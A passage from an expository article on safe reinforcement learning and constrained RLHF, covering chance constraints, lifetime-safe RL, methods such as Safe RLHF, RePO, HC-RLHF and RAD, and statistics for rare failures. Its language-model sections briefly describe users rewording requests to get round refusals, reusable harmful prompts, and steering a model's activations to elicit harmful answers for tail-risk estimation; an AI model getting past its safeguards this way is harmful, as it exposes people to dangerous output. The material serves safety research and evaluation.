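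Nor did the robots train on a chance constraint. It tended to stall learning, possibly because it gives only one yes-or-no signal per run. The researchers used the conservative per-step cost instead and smoothed it so that the agent also benefits from keeping its distance from the danger zone. Without discounting, this substitute guarantees the chance constraint. But discounting worked better in practice, and it loosens the guaranteed limit on unsafe runs from δ to

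δ × (1 − γⁿ) / ( n × (1 − γ) × γⁿ⁻¹ )

for a run of n steps. The humanoid's runs lasted ten seconds at 50 decisions a second, or 500 steps, with δ = 0.1. A γ of 0.9999 would raise the limit only to about 10.3%. A γ of 0.99 would raise it to about 3, which is meaningless for a probability.

In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid trained with the method learned to walk without tipping too far, to squat without dropping its hips below 40 cm, and to crawl with its head and hips no higher than 20 cm. Over five training runs per task, it broke these limits much less often than a robot trained with plain PPO. On squatting, the method was safer and performed better than CPO, and it was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO while performing very similarly. PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well when the penalty was the right size, but the right size depended heavily on the task.

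The policies also worked on a physical humanoid and a small drone without further training, and the drone dodged approaching obstacles. These demonstrations are encouraging, but they don't show whether the drone would stay within its permitted failure rate of one flight in 20.

### Limits that hold in every run

An *almost-sure constraint* requires a limit to hold with probability 1. It is the only constraint here that doesn't allow some runs to go wrong. The table shows which limits the two policies from the earlier example satisfy:

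| Limit | Costs 25 in every run | Costs 2,500 in 1% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost at most 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Cost above 100 in at most 5% of runs | Yes | Yes |
| Cost above 100 in at most 0.5% of runs | Yes | No |
| Cost at most 25 with probability 1 | Yes | No |

Tracking the remaining budget turns an almost-sure limit on total cost into a rule for each step. The agent starts with the full budget b and, after each cost c, updates it to (b − c)/γ, which must never fall below zero. Without discounting, a robot that has used 22 of a budget of 25 may take only actions that cost at most 3. It must also avoid any state that might leave it with no action within its remaining budget. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes the remaining budget in the state given to the policy. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists Sauté RL's safety guarantee as applying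 once training has converged, but not during training.

Planning around every dangerous state requires knowing every possible outcome of each action, however unlikely. No amount of data is enough to establish this, as with guarantees on the worst possible return. Methods that guarantee safety in every run therefore depend on knowledge of the environment. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues note in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that some methods for safe exploration assume known, deterministic transitions. Others assume an emergency policy that can take over and reset the agent. A shield, which replaces unsafe actions during a run, also depends on knowing which actions are unsafe.

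Sometimes no useful policy can satisfy the constraint. If every drive carries a tiny risk of a crash from a burst tyre, a car can meet an almost-sure limit on crashes only by never driving. Even when a solution exists, stricter limits usually reduce the return, as the survey notes. Chen and colleagues call safety in every possible run an ambitious goal and aim instead for safety with high probability.

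### What "lifetime safe" guarantees

Wachi and colleagues propose Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), which aims to keep a policy safe from learning through operation. The agent first learns entirely from recorded data, so this stage involves no new runs that could go wrong. The resulting policy takes a target return and a target cost as input and tries to achieve both. Its actual average cost can be well above or below the target, so PLS has to find targets that work.

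It starts from a pair of targets already known to be safe. After deploying the policy with one pair, it updates a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the average cost of other pairs and how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries only pairs whose predicted cost, plus a margin for uncertainty, is within the limit. The guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − Δ,

expected cost of the policy ≤ b, for every policy that PLS deploys

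The guarantee applies to expected cost, not the cost of each run. "Lifetime" refers to the whole sequence of deployed policies, and Δ is the permitted probability that at least one of them has an expected cost above b. With b = 25, a policy with a cost of 2,500 in 1% of runs and zero in the rest would satisfy the guarantee.

The proof is also less convincing for such a policy, because it assumes that errors in measuring average cost are normally distributed. If each measurement averaged the costs of 20 runs, 82% of measurements would be 0 and the rest would be 125 or more. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that accurate Gaussian process models aren't always possible and that a few unsafe deployments may occur.

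In tests on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 20, PLS was the only one of seven methods whose average cost stayed within the limit on every task. Another method used the same kind of policy but set the cost target equal to the limit instead of searching for a better one. Its average cost exceeded the limit on two tasks and was more than twice the limit on one of them. PLS also had the highest return among the safe methods on most tasks. These results support the claim about average cost, but averages don't show how often a single run exceeded the limit.

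### How risk accumulates over runs

Even a strict chance constraint can permit frequent failures if people use the policy often enough. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A risk of 0.1% per run gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 runs:

| Risk per run | 100 runs | 1,000 runs | 10,000 runs |
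| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The length of a run therefore matters as much as δ. The simulated spacecraft landed safely 95.3% of the time, which means a 62% chance of at least one violation in 20 landings. The humanoid's 10% limit applied to ten-second runs, so at that rate a robot working for an hour would have about 36 unsafe runs out of 360.

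If failures are correlated, the chance of at least one can be much lower, but each incident can be worse. Suppose a faulty software update has a 0.1% chance of making all 1,000 robots in a fleet fail on the same day, and nothing else can go wrong. Each robot still has a 0.1% risk of failing, and the expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of any failure that day is only 0.1%.

A designer who cares about the whole period of use can set a risk limit for that period and calculate the limit for each run from it. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 independent runs below 1%, each run may have a risk of only about 0.001%, which is 100 times stricter than 0.1%. The safety term in Lu and Yi's sample requirement grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is the safety margin, so making the margin 100 times smaller multiplies that term by 10,000.

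## Language models that are harmless on average

A small failure rate per run matters more for a language model than for most other systems because people use the same model so many times. A run is usually one prompt and one answer. The model is the policy, and it samples its answer one token at a time, so a prompt that usually gets a harmless answer can sometimes get a harmful one. Several research groups have used expected-cost limits, Seldonian tests and tail measures to make these answers less harmful.

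### Learning a score from comparisons

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, usually has three stages:

1. Train the model to imitate good example answers. The result is the *reference model*.
2. Show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. Train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their choices.
3. Adjust the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the reference model.

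The reward model gives each answer a score r, chosen so that

Pr(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

The formula predicts that people will prefer an answer 73% of the time if it scores one point higher than another, and 99.3% of the time if it scores five points higher. The score therefore measures how reliably people prefer an answer, not how much better it is.

### Separate scores for help and harm

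A single score mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank answers separately on each quality. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

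The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R, and the harmlessness rankings train a *cost model* C, which assigns higher costs to more harmful answers. Crowdworkers also labelled each answer as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm. Training on these labels pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise E[R] while keeping C at or below zero for every answer to every prompt. Because this is difficult with reinforcement learning, they used an expected-cost constraint instead:

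maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

The average covers both prompts and answers, and d sets how strict the limit is. They solved the problem with the Lagrangian method.

They applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, and from the second round on added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, a large improvement that the constraint itself doesn't require.

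### How harmless answers offset harmful ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit on average cost even though the second answer is harmful.

When costs can't be negative, Markov's inequality limits how often large costs occur. Negative costs weaken this protection. If the lowest possible cost is −20, a model can have an average cost of zero while 80% of its answers have a cost of 5 and the other 20% have a cost of −20. Letting negative costs offset positive ones also makes little sense as a measure of harm, because a firmer refusal might lower the cost of one answer from −5 to −15 but doesn't undo any damage from a dangerous answer to someone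 else.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the expected-cost constraint didn't make it safer. Their alternative, RePO, replaces the cost in the penalty with

max(C, 0)

A harmless answer then counts as zero, however low its cost. In the two-prompt example, the average becomes (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the penalty still applies. The average reaches zero only if essentially every answer has a cost of zero or less. Markov's inequality also applies again, so if the average is 0.1, at most 2% of answers can have a cost of 5 or more.

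The table compares the two methods. The cost model and GPT-4 judged safety on largely different sets of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Imitation only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
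| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

For Alpaca-7B, RePO's average cost is only slightly lower than Safe RLHF's, but its share of unsafe answers is less than half as large. RePO didn't reduce helpfulness in these tests. These results are good evidence for penalising harmful answers individually instead of averaging them with harmless ones.

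RePO still doesn't keep every answer within the limit, since the cost model rated about 4% of its answers to Alpaca-7B's test prompts as unsafe. In theory the penalty keeps growing as long as any harmful answers remain, but in practice Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training stable. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) also describes limiting the cost of every possible response as a hard problem to solve with neural networks, and uses expected cost instead. A more basic obstacle is that a standard language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so training alone can't bring the probability of a harmful answer to exactly zero.

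### High confidence in an average

Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets even the limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a Seldonian safety test in a method called HC-RLHF. The method trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to be at most τ. It then scores the model's answers to a separate test set of prompts and returns the model only if a t-test's upper bound on the average cost is also at most τ.

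The probability, over the draw of the data, that this returns a model with an average cost above τ is at most δ. The share of harmful answers can still be far larger than δ. Suppose the test set has 4,000 prompts, δ is 0.1 and the costs have a standard deviation of 15. The margin of error is then about 0.3, so a model with a measured average cost of −0.35 passes at τ = 0. If the costs are normally distributed, about 49% of its answers have a cost above zero.

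HC-RLHF also can't establish that a cost of zero is the boundary between harmless and harmful answers, because it trains its cost model only on comparisons, without the labels that Dai and colleagues used. Adding 10 to the cost of every answer would leave all the predicted choices unchanged.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the method on three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They used the same kind of preference data as Safe RLHF, with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmfulness. To check the guarantee, they trained the smallest model 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 data points, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 resulting models passed the test, and none had an average cost above the limit on a large held-out data set. Zero failures in 30 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result only just supports the promised maximum of 10%.

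In another experiment, they trained LLaMA3.2-3B with 72,000 samples and reserved 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits they tried, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. But they trained only once for each limit, so luck could explain the difference.

On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%. It judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. The pessimistic limit during training may therefore help in practice, even though the final guarantee covers only the average.

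### Comparing the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, try to control more than the average. Their method is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, or RAD, and is based on *first-order stochastic dominance*. In terms of costs, a new model satisfies this condition relative to a reference model if

q_new(u) ≤ q_ref(u) for every u from 0 to 1

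where q(u) is the u-quantile of cost. This means that for any threshold, the new model exceeds it no more often than the reference model does.

Dominance also controls every *spectral risk measure*, which is a weighted average of the quantiles:

risk = ∫ w(u) × q(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weights are never negative, never fall as the costs get worse, and average 1. Equal weights give the mean. A weight of 10 on the worst tenth of costs and zero elsewhere gives CVaR for the worst 10%. Weights can also increase gradually, as in w(u) = 2u. If the new model's cost is no higher at any quantile, none of these measures is higher either.

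RAD doesn't impose dominance directly. It estimates both models' quantiles from sampled answers and requires

gain = ∫ w(u) × max(q_ref(u) − q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ

The experiments used κ = 10. RAD trains on a smoothed version of the gain that comes from *optimal transport*, a mathematical theory of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another.

### The constraint can allow a worse tail

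The formula counts the quantiles where cost falls and ignores those where it rises. Suppose the costs are:

| | Reference model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best 90% of answers | 0 | −12 |
| Worst 10% of answers | 10 | 30 |
| Average | 1 | −7.8 |

With equal weights, the gain is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the new model passes even though the cost of its worst answers has tripled. An ordinary limit requiring the average to fall by 10 would reject it, because the average falls by only 8.8. In general,

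fall in average cost = gain − loss

where the loss adds up the quantiles that get worse. Requiring the average to fall by κ means that gain minus loss must be at least κ, whereas RAD with equal weights only requires this of the gain. As written, its constraint is therefore weaker than an expected-cost limit set at the same level.

Weighting by CVaR for the worst 10% would reject the new model, since its gain in that tail is zero. But the same problem can occur within the tail. Suppose the worst tenth of the reference model's answers all have a cost of 40, while half of the new model's worst tenth have a cost of 10 and the other half have a cost of 90. The half that improved produces a gain of 0.5 × 30 = 15, so the new model passes, even though CVaR rises from 40 to 50.

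Chittepu and colleagues state that their theorem guarantees the chosen risk measure falls by κ only if the loss is zero, and they report that the loss typically approaches zero near the end of training. Their main comparisons give gain minus loss, which doesn't show how much of the distribution got worse. Constraining the loss to be zero would enforce dominance directly.

Training discourages very harmful answers, because an answer gets a bonus for each improved quantile that its cost doesn't exceed, and the answers with the highest costs get none. But an answer with a cost of 30 and one with a cost of 300 may both get no bonus, in which case the safety term treats them the same.

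True dominance could still leave some users worse off. If a model stops giving dangerous answers about medicines and starts giving equally dangerous answers about electrical repairs, the overall distribution of costs may stay the same, because the condition compares sorted costs rather than the answers to each prompt.

### RAD in practice

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of seven weightings. They measured the share of safe answers on test prompts from BeaverTails, the data set they used to train the cost model. They then used GPT-4o-mini to compare each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a separate collection of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

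| Method or RAD weighting | Safe on BeaverTails | Less harmful than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | More harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| Equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| One quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 25.5% |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
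| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Five of the seven weightings produced more safe answers than Safe RLHF on BeaverTails. The other two produced fewer on average, although Chittepu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. On HarmBench, power and exponential weights gave the clearest gains, but several of the other differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

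The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and would rank below it on that measure alone, but it had a lower cost in the tail and produced the largest number of safe answers. The CVaR, one-quantile and linear versions scored lower on helpfulness than Safe RLHF, while the other four were about as helpful.

These results support giving more weight to the worst answers, but they don't establish that the constraint caused the improvement, because RAD and Safe RLHF also differ in their training signals.

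### Learned costs and unfamiliar prompts

All these methods depend on a cost model that makes errors. Dai and colleagues trained one on data from all three rounds of Safe RLHF. It correctly classified 85.8% of test answers as harmful or harmless, and it correctly identified the more harmful of two answers 70.4% of the time. Training a language model against the cost model's scores can favour harmful answers that it misclassifies as harmless, as with any imperfect reward.

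This could help explain why the cost model rated 90.6% of the Safe RLHF answers in Peng's comparison as safe, while GPT-4 rated only 51.2% that way. Different prompts probably account for some of the gap, and GPT-4 can also be wrong. A statistical test can give high confidence in the average score, but it can't correct errors in the scoring.

Applying the limit after training still requires a cost measure. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes LARA, a method that leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

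The guarantee for HC-RLHF also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. But users may ask about new subjects or rephrase a request to get around the model's refusals. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that even rewording a query without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

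### Rare answers at large scale

If one answer in a million is harmful, a billion answers will include about 1,000 harmful ones. Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day, so this could happen within a day.

Ordinary tests are far too small to rule out such a rate. If HC-RLHF's test had scored each of its 4,000 answers as either harmful or harmless, and none was harmful, the result would rule out only harm rates above about 0.058%, or 580,000 harmful answers in a billion, with 90% confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million answers with none harmful.

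Most tests also sample only one or a few answers to each prompt. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around refusals. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely next token, then sampled 10,000 random answers to each request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful likeliest answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
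| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge classified answers as harmful or harmless, and a few errors could inflate these figures. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. But it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so false alarms can't explain most of the higher figures unless the judge's error rate is much higher on the other models' answers.

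Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and reweight its harmful answers to estimate the original model's harm rate. Suppose 20% of the unsafe version's answers are harmful and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated harm rate is then 0.2 / 2,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of that size from 500 samples, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing requires. The estimate can still be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original model can give.

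In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how risk grows as people send more prompts. They measure each prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. For the riskiest prompts, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the threshold for the riskiest 1% of prompts is a probability of one in a million, and the threshold for the riskiest 0.1% is one in 10,000. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, for prompts that are ten times rarer. If it shrinks by a third for each of the next two tenfold steps, it reaches about −1.8. The forecast probability for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 is then about 1.7%, even though a test of 1,000 prompts may have included none close to that.

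Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of specific harmful text instead of sampling complete answers. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000 prompts, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts, were too low 72% of the time.

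The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt. An average harm rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt carries that risk, or that one prompt in a million always gets a harmful answer. The expected number of harmful answers is the same in both cases if users choose prompts at random. But in the second case, someone who finds such a prompt can reuse it and share it.

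## Measuring how bad a single run can be

The language-model tests counted harmful answers, but many published reinforcement learning results give only an average score and a margin of error. Suppose engineers test two delivery robots for 1,000 runs each. Robot A scores 85 in half its runs and 95 in the other half. Robot B scores 95 in 950 runs and −5 in the 50 runs where it hits something.

| Figure | Robot A | Robot B |
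| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 90 | 90 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Interquartile mean | 90 | 95 |
| 1% quantile | 85 | −5 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 85 | 45 |
| Runs with a collision | 0 | 50 |
| Worst run | 85 | −5 |

The standard error measures how precisely the tests estimate the mean. It shrinks as the engineers add runs, so more testing makes robot B's average look more trustworthy even though B still collides with things. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, ranks B first because it excludes every run with a collision.

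A low quantile shows the collisions only if the engineers choose the right one. B's 10% quantile is 95, for example, which misses them. CVaR includes them, but a value of 45 could equally describe a robot that returns 45 in a tenth of its runs. The number of collisions is the easiest figure to interpret, although a scratched bumper and an injured pedestrian count the same. The worst return tends to fall as testing goes on, so it means little without the number of runs. A plot of all 1,000 returns in order would show all of this, using data the engineers already have.

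### Testing several policies several times

A test also has to keep differences between training runs apart from differences between runs of one policy, the two parts of the variance separated earlier. A nested design measures both:

1. Train several policies with the same algorithm, each with its own seed and data.
2. Run each policy many times under the conditions it will meet in use.
3. Calculate the mean, low quantiles, CVaR and number of violations separately for each policy.
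4. Compare these figures across policies.

Suppose 20 policies complete 1,000 runs each, with 20 violations in total. If each policy has one violation, a company that trains one policy can expect a violation rate of around 0.1%. If a single policy has all 20, the pooled rate is the same, but the company has perhaps a 5% chance of ending up with a policy that fails in 2% of runs.

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) used a design like this in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robot tasks, then ran every final policy 30 times. For each kind of variation, they reported the interquartile range (the gap between the 25% and 75% quantiles) and added CVaR because the range leaves out the tails. They also measured how far performance fell from its peak during training, which matters for deciding when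 to stop.

SAC and TD3 had the best median performance, but both did relatively poorly on the measures of reliability across runs of a finished policy. SAC did poorly there even though it was more reliable than TD3 on every measure during training. The test was too small to measure the worst outcomes well, since thirty runs of a policy have a 74% chance of including none from its worst 1%.

### How many clean runs are enough

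If a policy fails with probability p in each run, independently, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that a clean test leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is therefore about 0.3%. Each failure during the test raises the number of runs required:

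| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Estimating the mean return takes far fewer runs than ruling out rare failures. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 400 runs are enough to estimate the mean to within 1 point with 95% confidence. But 400 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 0.7%.

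A run of the insulin controller is one day, so 30,000 clean runs amount to 82 years of dosing. Those days would also have to come from many patients, because one patient's days aren't independent and don't show how well the controller works for others.

The testers have to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose they plan 30,000 runs but extend the test to 47,000 if they see exactly one failure. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs on average then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. A good policy can also easily fail the test. One that fails once in 30,000 runs on average fails a third as often as the requirement allows, but has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure.

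The same arithmetic applies to training. If 20 training runs all produce acceptable policies, the 95% upper bound on the share of training runs that produce unacceptable ones is still 14%, and testing those 20 policies for longer won't lower it. A company that has already chosen its policy doesn't need this figure and can spend its whole budget on testing that policy. But if it chose the policy because it had no failures in testing, it needs new test runs, since among 20 policies that each fail on average once in 1,000 runs, about seven will complete 1,000 runs without a failure.

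A failure rate also needs a run length. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, show that, under certain conditions, the probability of staying safe for t steps eventually behaves like

constant × φ(starting state) × γᵗ

Here γ is a single number for the policy and its environment, not the discount factor, and φ measures how safe each starting state is. Risk therefore builds up over the steps of a long run much as it does over repeated runs. Testers could in principle estimate γ from shorter runs and extrapolate to longer ones. The formula assumes that the environment's behaviour doesn't change over time, so wear that the state doesn't record would make the forecast too optimistic.

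### Making failures more common in simulation

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by making failures more frequent and correcting for this afterwards, as in the tests that sampled from an unsafe version of a language model. Suppose a drone crashes if its altitude sensor fails at both of two critical moments, each with probability 1%, independently. The crash probability is one in 10,000. In a simulator, engineers raise the probability of each sensor failure to 50%, so a quarter of the runs end in a crash. They give each crash a weight of

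(0.01 / 0.5)² = 0.0004

and recover the right answer, 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001. With 1,000 runs, the standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Ordinary simulation would need more than three million runs for the same precision.

The correction relies on knowing how often sensors really fail. If the true figure is 2% rather than 1%, the true crash probability is four times the estimate. The altered simulation must also produce every important kind of failure often enough for the test to detect it. Suppose the drone has a second fault, which causes a crash in one run in 1,000 when the sensor works at both moments. The sensor works at both moments in only a quarter of the altered runs, so a test of 1,000 runs has a 78% chance of missing the fault. The engineers would then report a crash probability of about one in 10,000, with a small standard error, when the true figure is more than ten times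 that.

*Adversarial scenario generation* drops the correction and searches for conditions that make the policy fail. An optimiser might vary the timing of gusts and keep whichever changes bring the drone closest to the ground. This can find a weakness with far fewer runs than random testing. But the share of failures among the chosen scenarios doesn't estimate how often the policy will fail in use, and some of the scenarios may never occur. A search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them. The method assumes a realistic simulator and an adversary that can create the dangerous conditions the policy will meet in use.

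*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* combines a search for difficult situations with statistical bounds. The method first trains a policy and labels 1,000 of its runs as safe or unsafe. A neural network compresses each image from the simulator into a short list of numbers, and the method fits two boundaries around the safe states, one strict and one generous. States between the boundaries are "tentatively unsafe". The method searches for starting positions that lead to these states, trains the policy further from those positions and recalculates the bounds.

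If k of N runs violate the constraint and the boundary has m adjustable parameters, the underlying theorem requires

C(k + m − 1, k) × Pr(at most k + m − 1 violations in N runs at rate ε) ≤ δ

where C counts the ways of choosing k items from k + m − 1. With no violations and one parameter, this becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ, the rule for clean runs again. At N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.7%. The experiments use a simplified formula that gives an ε of zero in this case, so the reported bounds may be somewhat too low.

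The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation. CartPole is a pole-balancing task and Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Training | CartPole | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 21–48% | 11–41% |
| Then ordinary training | 21–43% | 20–45% |
| Then adversarial training | 10–19% | 9–24% |
| Then generated scenarios | 10–15% | 9–18% |

Generated scenarios gave the narrowest range on both tasks and also raised the average reward. The intervals are less misleading than a policy's average score, but the policies still break their constraints in roughly a tenth of runs or more. The guarantee also assumes that the sampled runs resemble those in deployment, which may not be true once a designer has changed the starting positions.

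### Reliability across training runs

Reinforcement learning researchers have paid more attention to differences between training runs than to bad runs of a finished policy. In *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020) argued that reported results should reflect how hard it is to choose an algorithm's settings. They drew settings at random for each training run and plotted the distribution of performance over 10,000 training runs on CartPole. So many training runs are practical only for small problems.

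In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that researchers usually did only three to ten training runs per task, partly because five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games took over 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 games that needed less computing, then drew smaller samples from the results. Reliable medians required about 50 to 100 runs, and one algorithm may have been better than another that published scores had ranked above it.

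For researchers who can't run that many, they recommended confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which is less sensitive to a few extreme scores. The interquartile mean is sensible for comparing algorithms but bad for finding failures, because the lowest quarter of scores can get much worse without changing it. They also recommended plotting the distribution of scores, which shows the low ones. But each score was an average over 100 runs of a trained policy, so even the plot can hide a policy that occasionally fails badly.

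Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) report in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many studies still give only the uncertainty in an average. They trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a normal distribution in a statistical test, so the standard deviation was often misleading.

On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of PPO's training runs failed, with scores near zero. These scores fell outside the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean. For example, if 70% of training runs score 100 and the rest score 0, the mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 46, so the band extends down only to 24.

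Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the range of possible scores. All figures in the table are percentages of this range, averaged over 48 tasks. The last column includes only the 21 tasks on which all four algorithms learned reasonably well at least some of the time.

| Algorithm | Median | 5th percentile | Gap from 5th to 95th |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
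| PPO | 28.9 | 20.6 | 29.3 |
| SAC | 26.4 | 22.2 | 19.9 |
| TD-MPC | 39.8 | 33.7 | 12.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 40.7 | 32.6 | 18.2 |

PPO has a higher median than SAC but a lower 5th percentile, and the same is true of TD-MPC2 compared with TD-MPC. Someone who can train only once might therefore prefer the algorithm with the lower median, although the comparison isn't equal because the algorithms trained for different lengths of time. Even TD-MPC's gap was more than twice the 5% that Tanaka and Mahmood consider reasonable, based on their tests of ordinary supervised learning.

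This measure still leaves out the worst 5% of training runs. It also averages returns over each training run, so it includes poor performance during learning but doesn't show how often the finished policy fails. Like the earlier 1%-CVaR figures for policy-improvement methods, these percentiles describe bad luck in training.

### Heavy tails in bandit algorithms

In a *multi-armed bandit*, a simple learning problem, an algorithm repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. Suppose it assigns one of two treatments to each new patient. Treatment A cures 80% of patients and treatment B cures 68%, but the algorithm has to learn this from the patients it treats. Its *regret* is the difference in cure rates, 0.12, multiplied by the number of patients who get B. The distribution of regret is over training runs, but in this example a run with high regret means fewer expected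 cures among the patients treated during training.

For a given problem, the lowest average regret that a generally reliable algorithm can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the number of patients, T. For these two treatments and 10,000 patients, the formula gives about 230 patients on treatment B, or 28 lost cures. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that algorithms which achieve this minimum have a heavy tail of regret. For many reward distributions, including normal ones,

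Pr(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

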